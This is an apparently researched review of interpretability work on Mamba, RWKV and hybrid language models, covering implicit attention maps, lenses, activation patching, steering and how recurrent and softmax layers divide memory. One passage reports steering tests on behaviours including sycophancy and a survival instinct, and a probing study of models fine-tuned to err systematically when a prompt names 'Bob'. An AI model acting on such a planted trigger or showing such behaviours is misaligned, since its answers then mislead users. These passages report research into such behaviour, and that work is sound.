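A second test compared the maps with word alignments that people had made for German-English translations. The error was 0.84 to 0.85 for the core matrix and 0.44 to 0.52 for LaTIM, using whichever layer gave the best result. MambaLRP, which combines all layers, had errors of 0.50 and 0.47 on the two Mamba-1 models. A version of LaTIM that also combined all layers did worse than MambaLRP, with errors of 0.68 and 0.69. Both tests assume that the model relies on the tokens a person would choose, which is plausible for copying but less certain for translation.

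The maps can also help diagnose errors. When a Mamba-2 model had to find the number stored under one of several keys and returned the wrong number, LaTIM showed that the model had not consistently focused on the correct key. The core matrix often pointed to misleading tokens.

### Vision models in 2026

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty et al., 2026) uses only one row of the matrix. VideoMamba classifies a video from a special token at the end of a backward scan, so the last state contains everything the scan passes on. *READ* splits that state exactly into one contribution per token and estimates how much each contribution changes the class score. The estimate is approximate because later layers transform the result. The method can discard each layer's state before processing the next, so it needs as little as 0.06 GB of extra memory. A fast version of MambaLRP needs 7 GB because it must keep every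 layer's activations.

The position of the last token distorts such maps. In the backward scan, the first frame comes just before the last token and therefore fades least. MambaLRP gave the first frame the highest score in 67% of clips from Kinetics-400, a dataset of human action videos, compared with about 6% expected by chance for 16 frames. READ reduced the figure to 28% by dividing each frame's score by a measure of how much any content at that position could have contributed. This correction changes what the scores measure, since a frame that fades less may really influence the prediction more.

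In tests that added and removed parts of instructional videos, READ was better than MambaLRP at identifying important frames, scoring 0.298 against 0.253, but worse at identifying regions within frames, scoring 0.467 against 0.564.

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) explains the difference between a model's score for an image and its score for a reference image, such as random noise. The contributions the method assigns add up almost exactly to that difference. On VMamba, an image classifier, the method beat MambaLRP when pixels were replaced with an average colour (4.16 against 3.88 on the smaller model), but had no clear advantage when they were blurred instead.

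They then tested whether the contributions predict the effect of changing the model's computation, by replacing the state carried over from each previous token with the corresponding state from the reference run. This memory's contribution was 30% of the score difference, but replacing it raised the score by 29% of the difference. With a blurred reference image, its contribution was 56%, while replacing it lowered the score by 15%. For very small changes, the contributions closely matched the measured effects, so the mismatch comes from interactions that matter when the change is large. Contributions can therefore sum exactly to the score difference without predicting the result of an intervention.

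*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared MambaLRP maps of vision models with recordings of where people looked. On natural images the maps covered nearly the same areas, but the strength of the scores had almost no correlation with human gaze. This comparison tests whether the model resembles people, so a faithful map would fail it if the model worked differently from them. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that, in vision models, softmax attention separated objects from backgrounds most clearly, followed by Mamba-2 and then linear attention. Its maps come from the models' internal features rather than from implicit attention matrices.

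### Where the picture misleads

A reader can treat softmax weights as shares, but implicit weights may be negative and need not add up to one. In the earlier Mamba-2 example, the third token's weights were 0.5, 0 and 1. If the second key were (−1,0), they would be 0.5, −0.5 and 1, and half of the second token's value would be subtracted from the output. Ali and colleagues plotted absolute values, which would give the first two tokens the same shade.

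They also rescaled each Mamba matrix so that its smallest entry became 0 and its largest 1. This makes a head with negligible weights look as active as one with large weights. They acknowledge that some columns in their plots look busy but have little activity in practice. The transformer plots used softmax weights without this rescaling, so visual similarity between the two sets of plots is weak evidence of similar computation.

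The absolute size of an implicit weight means little on its own. If a head's keys double and its values halve, every weight doubles but the output stays the same, so a researcher cannot compare the strength of two heads from their weights without also looking at the values. If the keys double and the queries halve, the weights and the output both stay the same, but every entry of the state doubles.

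A small weight can mean that two tokens never matched, or that they matched and the memory has faded. In Mamba-2, plotting the mask and the scores separately distinguishes the two cases. In Mamba-1, each weight is a sum over state entries that fade at different rates, so it can't be split this way. A low total over several layers can mean either that no layer used a token or that layers used it in opposite directions and their contributions cancelled. Trędowicz and colleagues check for cancellation by dividing the size of the total by the sum of the sizes of its parts.

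A token can also matter without having a large weight. Suppose a token's step size is large enough to erase the state, but its value is close to zero. It contributes almost nothing to later outputs, yet it removes the contributions of all earlier tokens. The matrix shows small weights on those earlier tokens but does not attribute them to the token that erased the state. MambaLRP also misses this effect because, as Kakati and Puhan explain, it treats the step sizes, keys and queries as constants.

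The convolution creates another dependence that the core matrix does not show. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) found that, in Mamba models trained on associative recall, the convolution left values in place but shifted keys by one token. After "m 7", the value 7 is stored under the key for "m", and a later "m" retrieves it. The core matrix has a large weight on 7 and none on the first "m", even though that "m" made the match possible. Folding the convolution into the matrix still does not show the dependence, because this accounts for the convolution's effect on values but not on keys. Transformers have a similar problem with induction, where the second head's weights do not show what the earlier head contributed.

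### The older dispute over attention weights

Pitorro and Treviso cite work on both sides of the debate over softmax attention weights. They cite Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) among the work finding that the weights alone do not always faithfully explain a model's decisions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) among the work finding the weights useful in applications.

In both softmax and recurrent layers, different sets of weights can produce the same output, which is one reason to doubt that the weights explain a prediction. In the example with weights 0.5, 0 and 1, the output is 7, but weights of 0, 1 and 1 would also give 7. Once a text has more tokens than a value has entries, a recurrent layer's output is always compatible with many different sets of weights. The matrix records which weights the layer computed, but a researcher has to intervene to establish that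 the prediction depended on those particular weights. Implicit matrices are also open to objections that softmax attention avoids, because softmax fixes the scale and sign of the weights.

### What the matrix leaves out

An implicit attention matrix connects the token that writes a value with the token that reads it, and omits the state in between. In the example with weights 0.5, 0 and 1, the state after the third token is (7, 0.5). The second token has a weight of zero, but half its value is still in the second entry of the state, and a later query of (0,1) would retrieve it. A zero in the matrix can therefore mean that the token's value is no longer in the state, or only that the current query does not retrieve it. In a transformer, a researcher could look up that token's own entry in the KV cache.

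The matrix also cannot show how the state encodes what it holds. In a Mamba-2 head, any invertible change of coordinates in the state, with matching changes to the queries and keys, leaves every weight the same. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, for example, the models' implicit attention maps closely matched the ideal pattern for a model that does not compress its context. Yet their states had no readable structure until they were projected onto the vocabulary, which made the stored pairs of keys and values visible.

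## What purely recurrent language models learn inside

An implicit attention matrix describes one mixer on one text, but a model's behaviour also depends on what its layers write to the residual stream and the state. So since 2024, researchers have applied methods developed for transformers to trained Mamba and RWKV models. Methods that only read or change the residual stream needed little modification. The clearest differences from transformers appeared inside the mixer, in where a model pairs a key with its value and in what its state keeps.

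### Lenses, steering and probes

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three such methods, one of which reads a model's intermediate predictions. A *logit lens* takes the residual stream at some layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to get a probability for every possible next token. A *tuned lens* first passes the residual stream through a linear map, trained separately for each layer to bring its prediction close to the model's final one. In Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and an RWKV-4 model of 3 billion, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses mostly returned the input token. Paulo and colleagues trace this to Mamba's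 use of the same matrix for input and output, a design choice unrelated to recurrence.

*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. The vector is the average difference between activations on answers that show the behaviour and answers that do not. A test of seven behaviours, including sycophancy and a survival instinct, compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. Some behaviours barely changed in either model.

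Recurrent models also allow steering through the state. Paulo and colleagues computed the same average difference for the state and added it once, at the last token before the response. This was enough to make an RWKV-5 model tell a story in French. Steering the residual stream and the state together had less effect than the sum of steering each alone, possibly because a change to the residual stream already reaches the state.

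The third method tests for knowledge that a model does not express. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and the transformer BTLM to answer correctly when a prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers applied to the residual stream, on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could identify the correct answers to hard Bob questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best probing method scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. A detector of unusual activations in the Bob cases scored 0.82 on Mamba and 0.85 on BTLM.

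These methods need a residual stream but make no assumptions about the mixer, so their success provides little evidence about the recurrence itself. Paulo and colleagues left the study of circuits to later work.

### Shared features and a delayed induction circuit

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared the contents of the residual streams of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which share a tokenizer and training data. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions, called *features*, respond to something recognisable, such as a punctuation mark or a topic. Each layer's autoencoder had 24,576 features. For every Pythia feature, the team searched for the Mamba feature whose activity over a million tokens correlated with it most strongly, and they repeated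 the search on two other sets of features for comparison:

| Where the matching features came from | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same Pythia model, with newly trained autoencoders | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |

Replacing the transformer with Mamba therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 compared with training the transformer again. Matching features also tended to lie at the same relative depth. However, the average mostly reflects simple features. Correlations close to 1 were mostly for single-token features, such as digits or word endings, while more complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so this drop does not by itself indicate a difference in architecture.

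Wang and colleagues then looked for the induction circuit in Mamba by replacing activations along selected paths through the network. The recurrent state in layer 17 of 24 mattered most. When a transformer processes "Tamsin Orrery walked", it combines information about the two names at "Orrery". In Mamba, the short convolution in layer 17 combines them one token later, at "walked", where the layer writes both into its state. When "Tamsin" appears again, the model retrieves "Orrery" from the state.

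They call this delay the *off-by-one motif*. They found it again in an early look at a second task but could not explain the delay, since the convolution could also combine the two names at "Orrery". They conclude that the two models implement the same algorithm. This is true of the pairing and retrieval steps, but the transformer uses two layers for them, while Mamba does both in one layer with its convolution and state. They compared the circuits by inspection and did not measure how similar they are.

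### Where Mamba recalls facts

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used activation patching on 400 facts in Mamba and Pythia models of 2.8 billion parameters each. One prompt, for example, asked which sport Michael Jordan played professionally. They replaced his name with Pelé's, which changed the answer from basketball to soccer, and then restored one activation at a time from the original run. The effect of an activation is the share of the lost probability that it brings back:

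effect = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_original − p_corrupted)

All three terms are probabilities of the original answer, so an effect of 1 means full recovery. Restoring the residual stream had strong effects at the last token of the person's name in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in GPT models.

Within layers, Mamba matched transformers only partly. In transformers, the feed-forward networks matter at the name and attention matters at the end of the prompt. Like attention, the output of Mamba's recurrent core matters only at the end of the prompt. But Sen Sharma and colleagues found no Mamba component with a strong effect only at the name. When they blocked individual paths there, they found that the core, the gate and the output matrix all contributed. Mamba-1 has no separate feed-forward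 network, so this difference may come from its merged block rather than from the recurrence. Models that alternate recurrent mixers with feed-forward networks, such as Mamba-3, would test this better.

The team also changed facts with *ROME*, a method that makes a small, targeted change to one weight matrix. An edit might make the model name Emmanuel Macron as the president of England. A good edit should still hold when the prompt is reworded and should leave related facts unchanged. In Mamba, ROME worked on any of the three large matrices in the block in many early and middle layers, but edits to the gate and output matrices became less effective after about layer 43 of 64.

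Methods that cut the connection between two chosen tokens were harder to transfer to Mamba. In softmax attention, a researcher can cut that connection by setting a single weight to zero. Mamba has no separate connection for each pair of tokens, because information passes through a convolution and a state that mixes all the earlier tokens.

### Restoring a corrupted key

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (2025), Arora, Rathi and colleagues compared mechanisms more directly by training small two-layer models with different mixers on associative recall. Each sequence contained 32 key-value pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 items, followed by one query. They trained on about 100,000 sequences and tuned the learning rate separately for each type of model.

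Take the shorter sequence "A 2 C 3 F 9", followed by the query "C". If another letter replaces the first C, the model can no longer know that the answer is 3. Arora and colleagues made this change and then restored one activation from the intact sequence at the input to the second layer. The position at which this brings back the correct answer shows what the first layer has already done:

- At the value, 3, a recovery means that the first layer has moved the identity of C to the 3, as in induction.
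- At the query, the final C, a recovery means that the first layer has already retrieved the answer.
- At the original C, a recovery means that the second layer still has to do both the pairing and the retrieval.

The table gives the probability of the correct answer in per cent for models of width 256:

| Model | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
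| Softmax attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Softmax attention and Based use two-layer induction, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena (a long-convolution model) retrieve the answer in a single layer. H3 and BaseConv stayed below 9%.

Based alternates convolutions with linear attention, so it has a fixed-size state and no softmax. The split between the two mechanisms therefore does not match the division between softmax attention and recurrence. Based's layout partly determines its mechanism. Its first layer is a convolution, which can move a key to a neighbouring value but cannot search for a matching key, so the search cannot happen before the second layer.

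Tests of one-layer models confirmed the difference. Softmax attention and Based both failed at the task, while Mamba answered 96.3% of queries correctly, compared with 91.3% for two-layer Mamba.

### The role of the short convolution

Arora and colleagues next asked how Mamba pairs keys with values in a single layer. Its short convolution normally covers four tokens. Mamba still learned the task when the convolution covered only two tokens, but failed when it covered one or was removed. A convolution over one token doesn't include the previous token, so it cannot combine a key with its value.

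The team then restored activations inside the layer, at the output of the convolution. In one of the ten trained Mamba models that performed well enough to analyse, the convolution moved information about the key to the value. In the other nine, it moved this information to the next key, so in the example, the model combines C and 3 at F. Wang and colleagues had found the same delay in a Mamba model trained on ordinary text. The delay is common but not necessary, since the models in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* paired each key with its value at the value's position.

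Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction, with the convolution doing the pairing and the recurrent core doing the retrieval. On this reading, softmax attention and Mamba follow similar steps but use different components for them. A researcher who looked only at the vectors between layers would miss Mamba's intermediate step because it happens inside the layer.

Other experiments cast doubt on whether Mamba needs the convolution. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained one-layer models on a version of associative recall with several queries per sequence, after a much finer search for suitable learning rates than earlier studies had made:

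| One-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 2% |
| Softmax attention with a short convolution | 99% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without its convolution | 98% |
| Mamba's recurrent core with a separate feed-forward network | 98% |

Several queries per sequence give a model more feedback from each training example, which may be why Mamba could learn without the convolution here but not in Arora and colleagues' experiments. Okpekpe and Orvieto did not intervene on activations, so how this Mamba forms its pairs is unknown. Their results suggest that the convolution makes the pairing easier to learn, but that the recurrent core can learn it without the convolution. They also show that a short convolution gives softmax attention the same single-layer ability, so the ability is not unique to Mamba. Mamba-3 has no short convolution, so findings about the convolution may not apply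 to it.

### When keys and values are not neighbours

In ordinary text, related words are often several tokens apart, and the distance varies. A reader of "John had chicken and Mary had pork" would still know who ate the chicken if the first "had" became "decided to have some". Arora and colleagues imitated this with *associative treecall*, a task in which a random grammar generates nested sequences. The model is given one symbol and has to output its parent in the tree, which may be any of several positions away. A convolution with fixed weights is poorly suited to this because the distance varies.

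Mamba nevertheless matched or outperformed every other design at every width. The mechanisms were largely the same as before, with softmax attention and Based using two-layer induction and Mamba using single-layer retrieval. This time Mamba also learned the task without its convolution, scoring 93.4% at width 256 compared with 92.2% for Based. Restoring the activation at the value now recovered most of the performance, so Mamba without the convolution had learned two-layer induction, as softmax attention does. The same recurrent core can support either mechanism, depending on the task and the components around it.

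Two-layer induction did not generalise better, either. The team kept a fifth of the possible query-answer combinations out of training, and softmax attention at width 256 then scored 95.6% on familiar combinations but 68.1% on new ones. Mamba generalised to some extent, but less well than attention. Each model used the same mechanism on new combinations as on familiar ones. All of these models were tiny and trained on artificial data, so the experiments are better evidence of which mechanisms a mixer can learn than of which ones a large language model uses.

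### The heads behind multiple-choice answers

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. They began by asking why recurrent models match transformers on many tests of knowledge but do worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, unless they train for much longer. MMLU requires the letter of the correct option, so a model has to know the answer and also find its letter in the prompt.

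To separate these two abilities, they removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, one at a time. Scores on knowledge tests declined gradually, while the MMLU score stayed nearly level until they removed one particular layer, and then it collapsed. They kept the shortest version that still did well, with about 4 billion parameters. In its last two layers, a single head each was enough:

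| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| One in each | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Only the one in the last layer | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Only the one in the layer before | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so without either head the model could no longer choose a letter, although its knowledge scores did not change. Bick and colleagues call the earlier head a *gather head*. It collects the content of each answer option into the vector at the option's last token, a line break. At the end of the prompt, the later *aggregate head* gives the most weight to the line break after the correct option.

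They found the same division of labour in two recurrent models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. In these too, a few heads out of thousands accounted for most of the mechanism's effect. Llamba is a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, so it may have inherited the mechanism from a transformer. Falcon-Mamba was not trained to imitate a transformer, so it is better evidence that recurrent models develop the mechanism independently.

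The recurrent heads did this less well. Their implicit attention patterns were smoother, which makes it hard to give one token a large weight and its neighbour almost none, and the task had to be spread across several heads. When Bick and colleagues replaced one of these heads with softmax attention in a trained recurrent model, the MMLU score rose more than when they put it anywhere else. They conclude that the gap in recall between the two families comes from a few heads rather than the whole model, and report that results on tests of mathematics and multi-step reasoning depend on these heads in a similar way.

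This explains failures on prompts as short as a multiple-choice question, where the state has plenty of room and the difficulty is selecting the right token, but not failures on random texts too long for the state to hold. An attention head removes that capacity limit by adding a KV cache.

Bick and colleagues also disagree with Arora and colleagues about whether the two families use different mechanisms, and attribute the disagreement to Arora and colleagues' tiny models and artificial tasks. The tree task could reconcile the two findings. Arora and colleagues suggest that Mamba's two-layer induction on that task may explain the transformer-like mechanism that Bick and colleagues found in natural language, where a short convolution often cannot reach from a key to its value.

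### A lens for the recurrent state

Most of these studies examined the residual stream or layer outputs. Barez and colleagues leave open whether recurrent states use *superposition*, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied the recurrent state with the *Jacobian lens*, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues had introduced for transformers earlier that year.

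A logit lens treats an intermediate vector as if it were already in the form that the output matrix expects. A Jacobian lens instead estimates how the remaining layers would transform the vector. For a residual vector h_t in a given layer, the lens is the matrix

J = average of ∂(z_t + z_(t+1) + …) / ∂h_t

where z_t is the residual vector after the last layer. Each derivative measures how a small change in h_t would change the final vectors at the current and later tokens. Wang and Reid averaged these derivatives over 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text. To read a vector, they multiply it by J, apply the final normalisation and output matrix, and see which words rank highest. Unlike a tuned lens, the Jacobian lens involves no training on predictions.

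To read the state, Wang and Reid take the derivative with respect to S_t instead of h_t. One version of the lens follows only the path through the layer's current output, and the other also includes the effects of S_t on later states. In the earlier Mamba-2 example, the state after the second token is (2,1), and the second query, (0,1), reads only the second entry, so the first has no effect on the current output. But raising the first entry by 1 would raise the third output by 0.5, because the third token halves the state and then reads that entry. Only the second version of the lens counts this effect.

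For the main test, Wang and Reid used six kinds of prompt that require an unstated intermediate concept. One prompt asks which country lies north of the US state that contains the Space Needle, and the concept to find is "Seattle". A score of 1 means that the lens ranks the concept first in at least one layer for every prompt, and 0 means that it never appears in the top 100. The results for a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, using the version of the state lens that includes later states, were:

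| Task | Logit lens, residual stream | Jacobian lens, residual stream | Jacobian lens, state | Both Jacobian lenses combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.379 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual mapping | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
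| Typing errors | 0.292 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state lens beat both residual lenses on all six tasks. On order of operations, it scored 0.795 against 0.460 for the residual Jacobian lens, but this gap is partly because the Jacobian lens read the residual stream poorly. The simpler logit lens scored 0.647 on the same task. When Wang and Reid shuffled the entries of the state before applying the lens, no score exceeded 0.17, so the state's size alone does not explain the result. Combining the two Jacobian lenses improved on the better one in five of the six tasks, so the residual stream and the state reveal partly different information.

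The state's advantage was less consistent in other models. The better version of the state lens for each task beat the residual Jacobian lens on five of six tasks in Mamba-1, five in one variant of Mamba-3, and four in another.

Some concepts also stayed readable for longer in the state than in the residual stream. In the Space Needle prompt, "Seattle" ranked first in one layer's state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned at the last token. But in a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" became readable only in the residual stream.

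A broader test used lists of 80 words. Late in the list, the state lens's top five predictions across each model's layers included an average of 7.5 earlier words for Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2. A residual lens found 2.1 for Pythia. The recurrent models did not necessarily remember more, because Pythia keeps its earlier words in a KV cache that the lens does not read.

### Editing what the lens finds

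A concept that a lens can read may still have no effect on the model's answer. Wang and Reid tested this by editing activations along the directions that the lens assigns to two concepts. One method, *coordinate exchange*, swaps the amounts of the two concepts in the activation. Their own method, *sign-guarded steering*, always pushes the activation from the old concept towards the new one.

In the easier test, the edited model only has to name the new concept. If it was about to answer a question about countries with "Canada", an edit towards Brazil succeeds if "Brazil" is among the five most likely next tokens. In the harder test, the model has to use the new concept. If a question about a country's language depends on Brazil, an edit towards Mexico should change the answer to "Spanish". The table gives success rates for edits to the residual stream and state together, or to the residual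 stream alone in Pythia:

| Test and method | Pythia | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept, exchange | 61% | 19% | 34% | 28% |
| Naming the concept, guarded steering | 75% | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| Using the concept, exchange | 6% | 7% | 8% | 7% |

Guarded steering made the recurrent models name the new concept almost every time, but this control did not extend to reasoning. After an edit from Einstein to Newton, a question about the scientist's first name should give "Isaac", but the models often answered with the new concept itself. In Mamba-3, guarded steering of the state alone gave the correct answer in 16 of 90 cases, while steering both the state and the residual stream gave it in none.

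Scores on the harder test could not be high, because these models answered only 19 to 27 of the 90 questions correctly before any edit. Pythia did as badly as the recurrent models, so the weak results do not suggest a problem specific to recurrence.

Wang and Reid erased up to ten of the most active lens directions from Mamba-2's state at each token, in the middle half of the layers. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. When they applied the same procedure to the residual stream, 22 of the 37 stayed correct. The state lens therefore finds content that is in the state, but Mamba-2 may not need that content for these answers, or may also hold it elsewhere.

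### Steering by scaling activations

Lens-based edits add or exchange particular concepts. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead tried to improve a model's general performance by multiplying some of its activations by a constant. They used implicit attention maps to weight and combine the hidden states in each layer of Mamba-130M, then divided the result into 768 *activation subspaces*. They looked for a layer that limits the flow of information and chose layer 20 of 24. Removing it changed the model's predictions far more than removing either neighbouring layer.

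Within that layer, Mohan and colleagues selected the 668 subspaces whose activity varied most with Mamba's step size, then switched off each one in turn to measure how much accuracy fell. In the final intervention, they multiplied 435 of them by five and another 155 by two, with no retraining. They tuned these factors only on general text and report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

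The evidence for a narrow bottleneck is weaker than that figure suggests. The intervention scales 590 of the 768 subspaces, or 77%. The paper also gives conflicting results on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The text reports a gain of 17.5%, but a table shows 72.5% accuracy both with and without steering. On RULER, a set of long-context tests that the team ran at 1,000 tokens, the average rose from 72.6% to 78.3% for the smallest Mamba model but only from 85.1% to 86.8% for the one with 2.8 billion parameters.

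Mohan and colleagues also redesigned Mamba to avoid the bottleneck and trained the new version from scratch. At the smallest size, it averaged 81.7% on RULER. The redesign combined seven changes, including a sparse form of attention. Because the team did not test them separately, the improvement cannot confirm that the bottleneck in layer 20 limited the original model.

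## How recurrent and softmax layers divide the work in hybrid models

Most large language models with recurrent layers are hybrids that also contain softmax attention. The recurrent layers keep memory use low, and the softmax layers give access to individual earlier tokens. In experiments in 2026, the softmax layers did nearly all the exact lookup, while the recurrent layers helped determine what to look up and carried instructions about how to answer.

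### Hybrids in use

Most hybrids stack the two kinds of layer in a repeating order, with the recurrent layers in the majority:

| Model | Recurrent mixer | Recurrent layers | Softmax layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, largest version | Gated DeltaNet | 45 | 15 |
| Kimi Linear | KDA | 20 | 7 |
| Ling 2.5 | Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention | 7 for each softmax layer | – |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Mamba-2 | 40 | 8 |
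| Nemotron-H | Mamba-2 | 24 | 4 |
| Granite-4.0-H, smaller versions | Mamba-2 | 36 | 4 |

The first four rows come from *Hybrid attention* by Raschka, who finds the ratio more informative than the label "hybrid". The last two rows come from two experimental papers, *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) and *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026). Falcon-H1 has a different layout, in which each block runs attention and a state-space mixer in parallel (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, 2026).

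Only the softmax layers need a KV cache, so the ratio of recurrent to softmax layers largely determines how much memory a hybrid saves. In Kimi Linear, 20 of the 27 mixers have no KV cache, which saves 74% if the softmax layers stay the same. *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) reports a reduction of up to 75% and generation up to six times faster with a million tokens of context. On all the tasks tested, the hybrid also outperformed an identically trained model with softmax attention in every layer. Most comparisons between released models are weaker evidence because, as Raschka points out, the models also differ in data, size and software.

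Hybrids are now common among open models but are not the standard design. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers 101 entries in a gallery of open models. As of about September 2026, 21 of these combined recurrent layers with softmax attention, while 27 mixed local attention with full attention. Only one, xLSTM 7B, had no attention. The gallery includes old models and several sizes of the same model, so these counts are only a rough guide to what developers now choose.

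Some large models now use hybrid designs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 softmax layers, according to Raschka's *Blog and Notes*. Other leading open models process long texts more efficiently without recurrence. DeepSeek V4 uses compressed forms of attention, and Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, uses sliding windows.

Two companies moved away from recurrent layers. IBM promoted its Granite 4.0 hybrids as much faster and more memory-efficient than ordinary transformers of similar size. The next generation, described in *Granite 4.1 LLMs*, is a standard transformer with softmax attention throughout. IBM reports that Granite 4.1 is better at following instructions, coding and mathematics, but it emphasizes data selection and several stages of training when describing the new models, so the improvement is not good evidence against recurrent layers.

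Lynskey's *Beyond Standard LLMs* recounts that the Chinese company MiniMax used a linear-attention hybrid for its M1 model and went back to full attention for M2. The later M3.1 Flash, from October 2026, uses *sparse attention* in all 60 layers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Sparse attention applies the softmax to a selected subset of earlier tokens, which saves computation without merging those tokens into a state.

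Some hybrids now use sparse attention too. Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps all 69 recurrent layers of K3 but uses sparse attention in the other 24. Alibaba previewed the design of Qwen4 in August 2026 with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which combines Gated DeltaNet with sparse attention. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that on 4 December Alibaba released the weights of a smaller model with its latest architecture. Most of the experiments below used earlier hybrids, so their results may not hold when the softmax layers attend only to selected tokens.

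### Keeping one memory and dropping the other

A hybrid model keeps two memories of earlier text, a KV cache and a set of recurrent states. Afendulev and colleagues tested what each contributes by splitting a prompt into a context and a query. They ran the model on the context, saved both memories, and then ran it on the query with both memories, only the cache, or only the states. Every layer still processed the query normally, so the test changed only what the model carried over from the context.

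They used four simple tasks. The model had to give the value stored under a key, give the item at a certain position in a list, answer in a language that the context had specified, or keep up a persona such as a pirate. Each cell gives the score in per cent with both memories, with only the cache, and with only the states:

| Model | Value under a key | Item in a list | Output language | Persona |
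|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 / 89 / 0 | 100 / 98 / 0 | 97 / 1 / 70 | 69 / 14 / 49 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 100 / 64 / 0 | 96 / 83 / 0 | 94 / 1 / 79 | 71 / 6 / 28 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 100 / 85 / 0 | 100 / 96 / 2 | 96 / 25 / 41 | 80 / 33 / 18 |
| Kimi Linear | 99 / 94 / 0 | 95 / 91 / 0 | 94 / 0 / 77 | 99 / 14 / 80 |
| Jamba2-3B | 59 / 77 / 0 | 79 / 40 / 0 | 63 / 7 / 55 | 98 / 36 / 75 |

Exact retrieval depended on the cache in all nine hybrids tested. The states alone gave no correct values, even with short dictionaries, so lack of space does not explain the failure. Output language depended mainly on the states in every model. Persona usually did too, but in the two larger Falcon-H1 models the cache preserved it better than the states did. The scores were 29% for the cache and 25% for the states in the 7-billion-parameter model, and 33% and 18% in the 34-billion-parameter model.

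The language task tests separately whether a model can report an instruction and whether it can follow it. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B named the requested language in English in 90% of cases but gave its name in that language in only 5%. With only the states, the figures were 10% and 95%. The instruction was therefore available in the cache, but the model needed the recurrent states to follow it. Falcon-H1-34B, by contrast, named the language in English in 65% of cases with only the states, so its states preserved at least one specific fact in a form that it could report.

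### Mixing memories from two contexts

Dropping a memory creates a mismatch that never arises in normal use, because a model updates its cache and states together at every token. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch, rather than missing information, may cause some of the failures. They therefore also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent states from another. The two contexts had dictionaries with the same keys but different values, and different instructions about the output language.

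In all nine models, the answer's value matched the context that supplied the cache in essentially every case. Its language usually matched the context that supplied the states. Both matched in at least 99% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, but in only 71% to 72% in Falcon-H1-34B.

Both memories in this test come from real text, although the combination is still artificial. The recurrent states come from a context that pairs the same key with a different value, and the model answered with the value from the cache. The cache therefore determines the answer in this test when the two memories disagree, but the recurrent states may still contain some trace of their own value.

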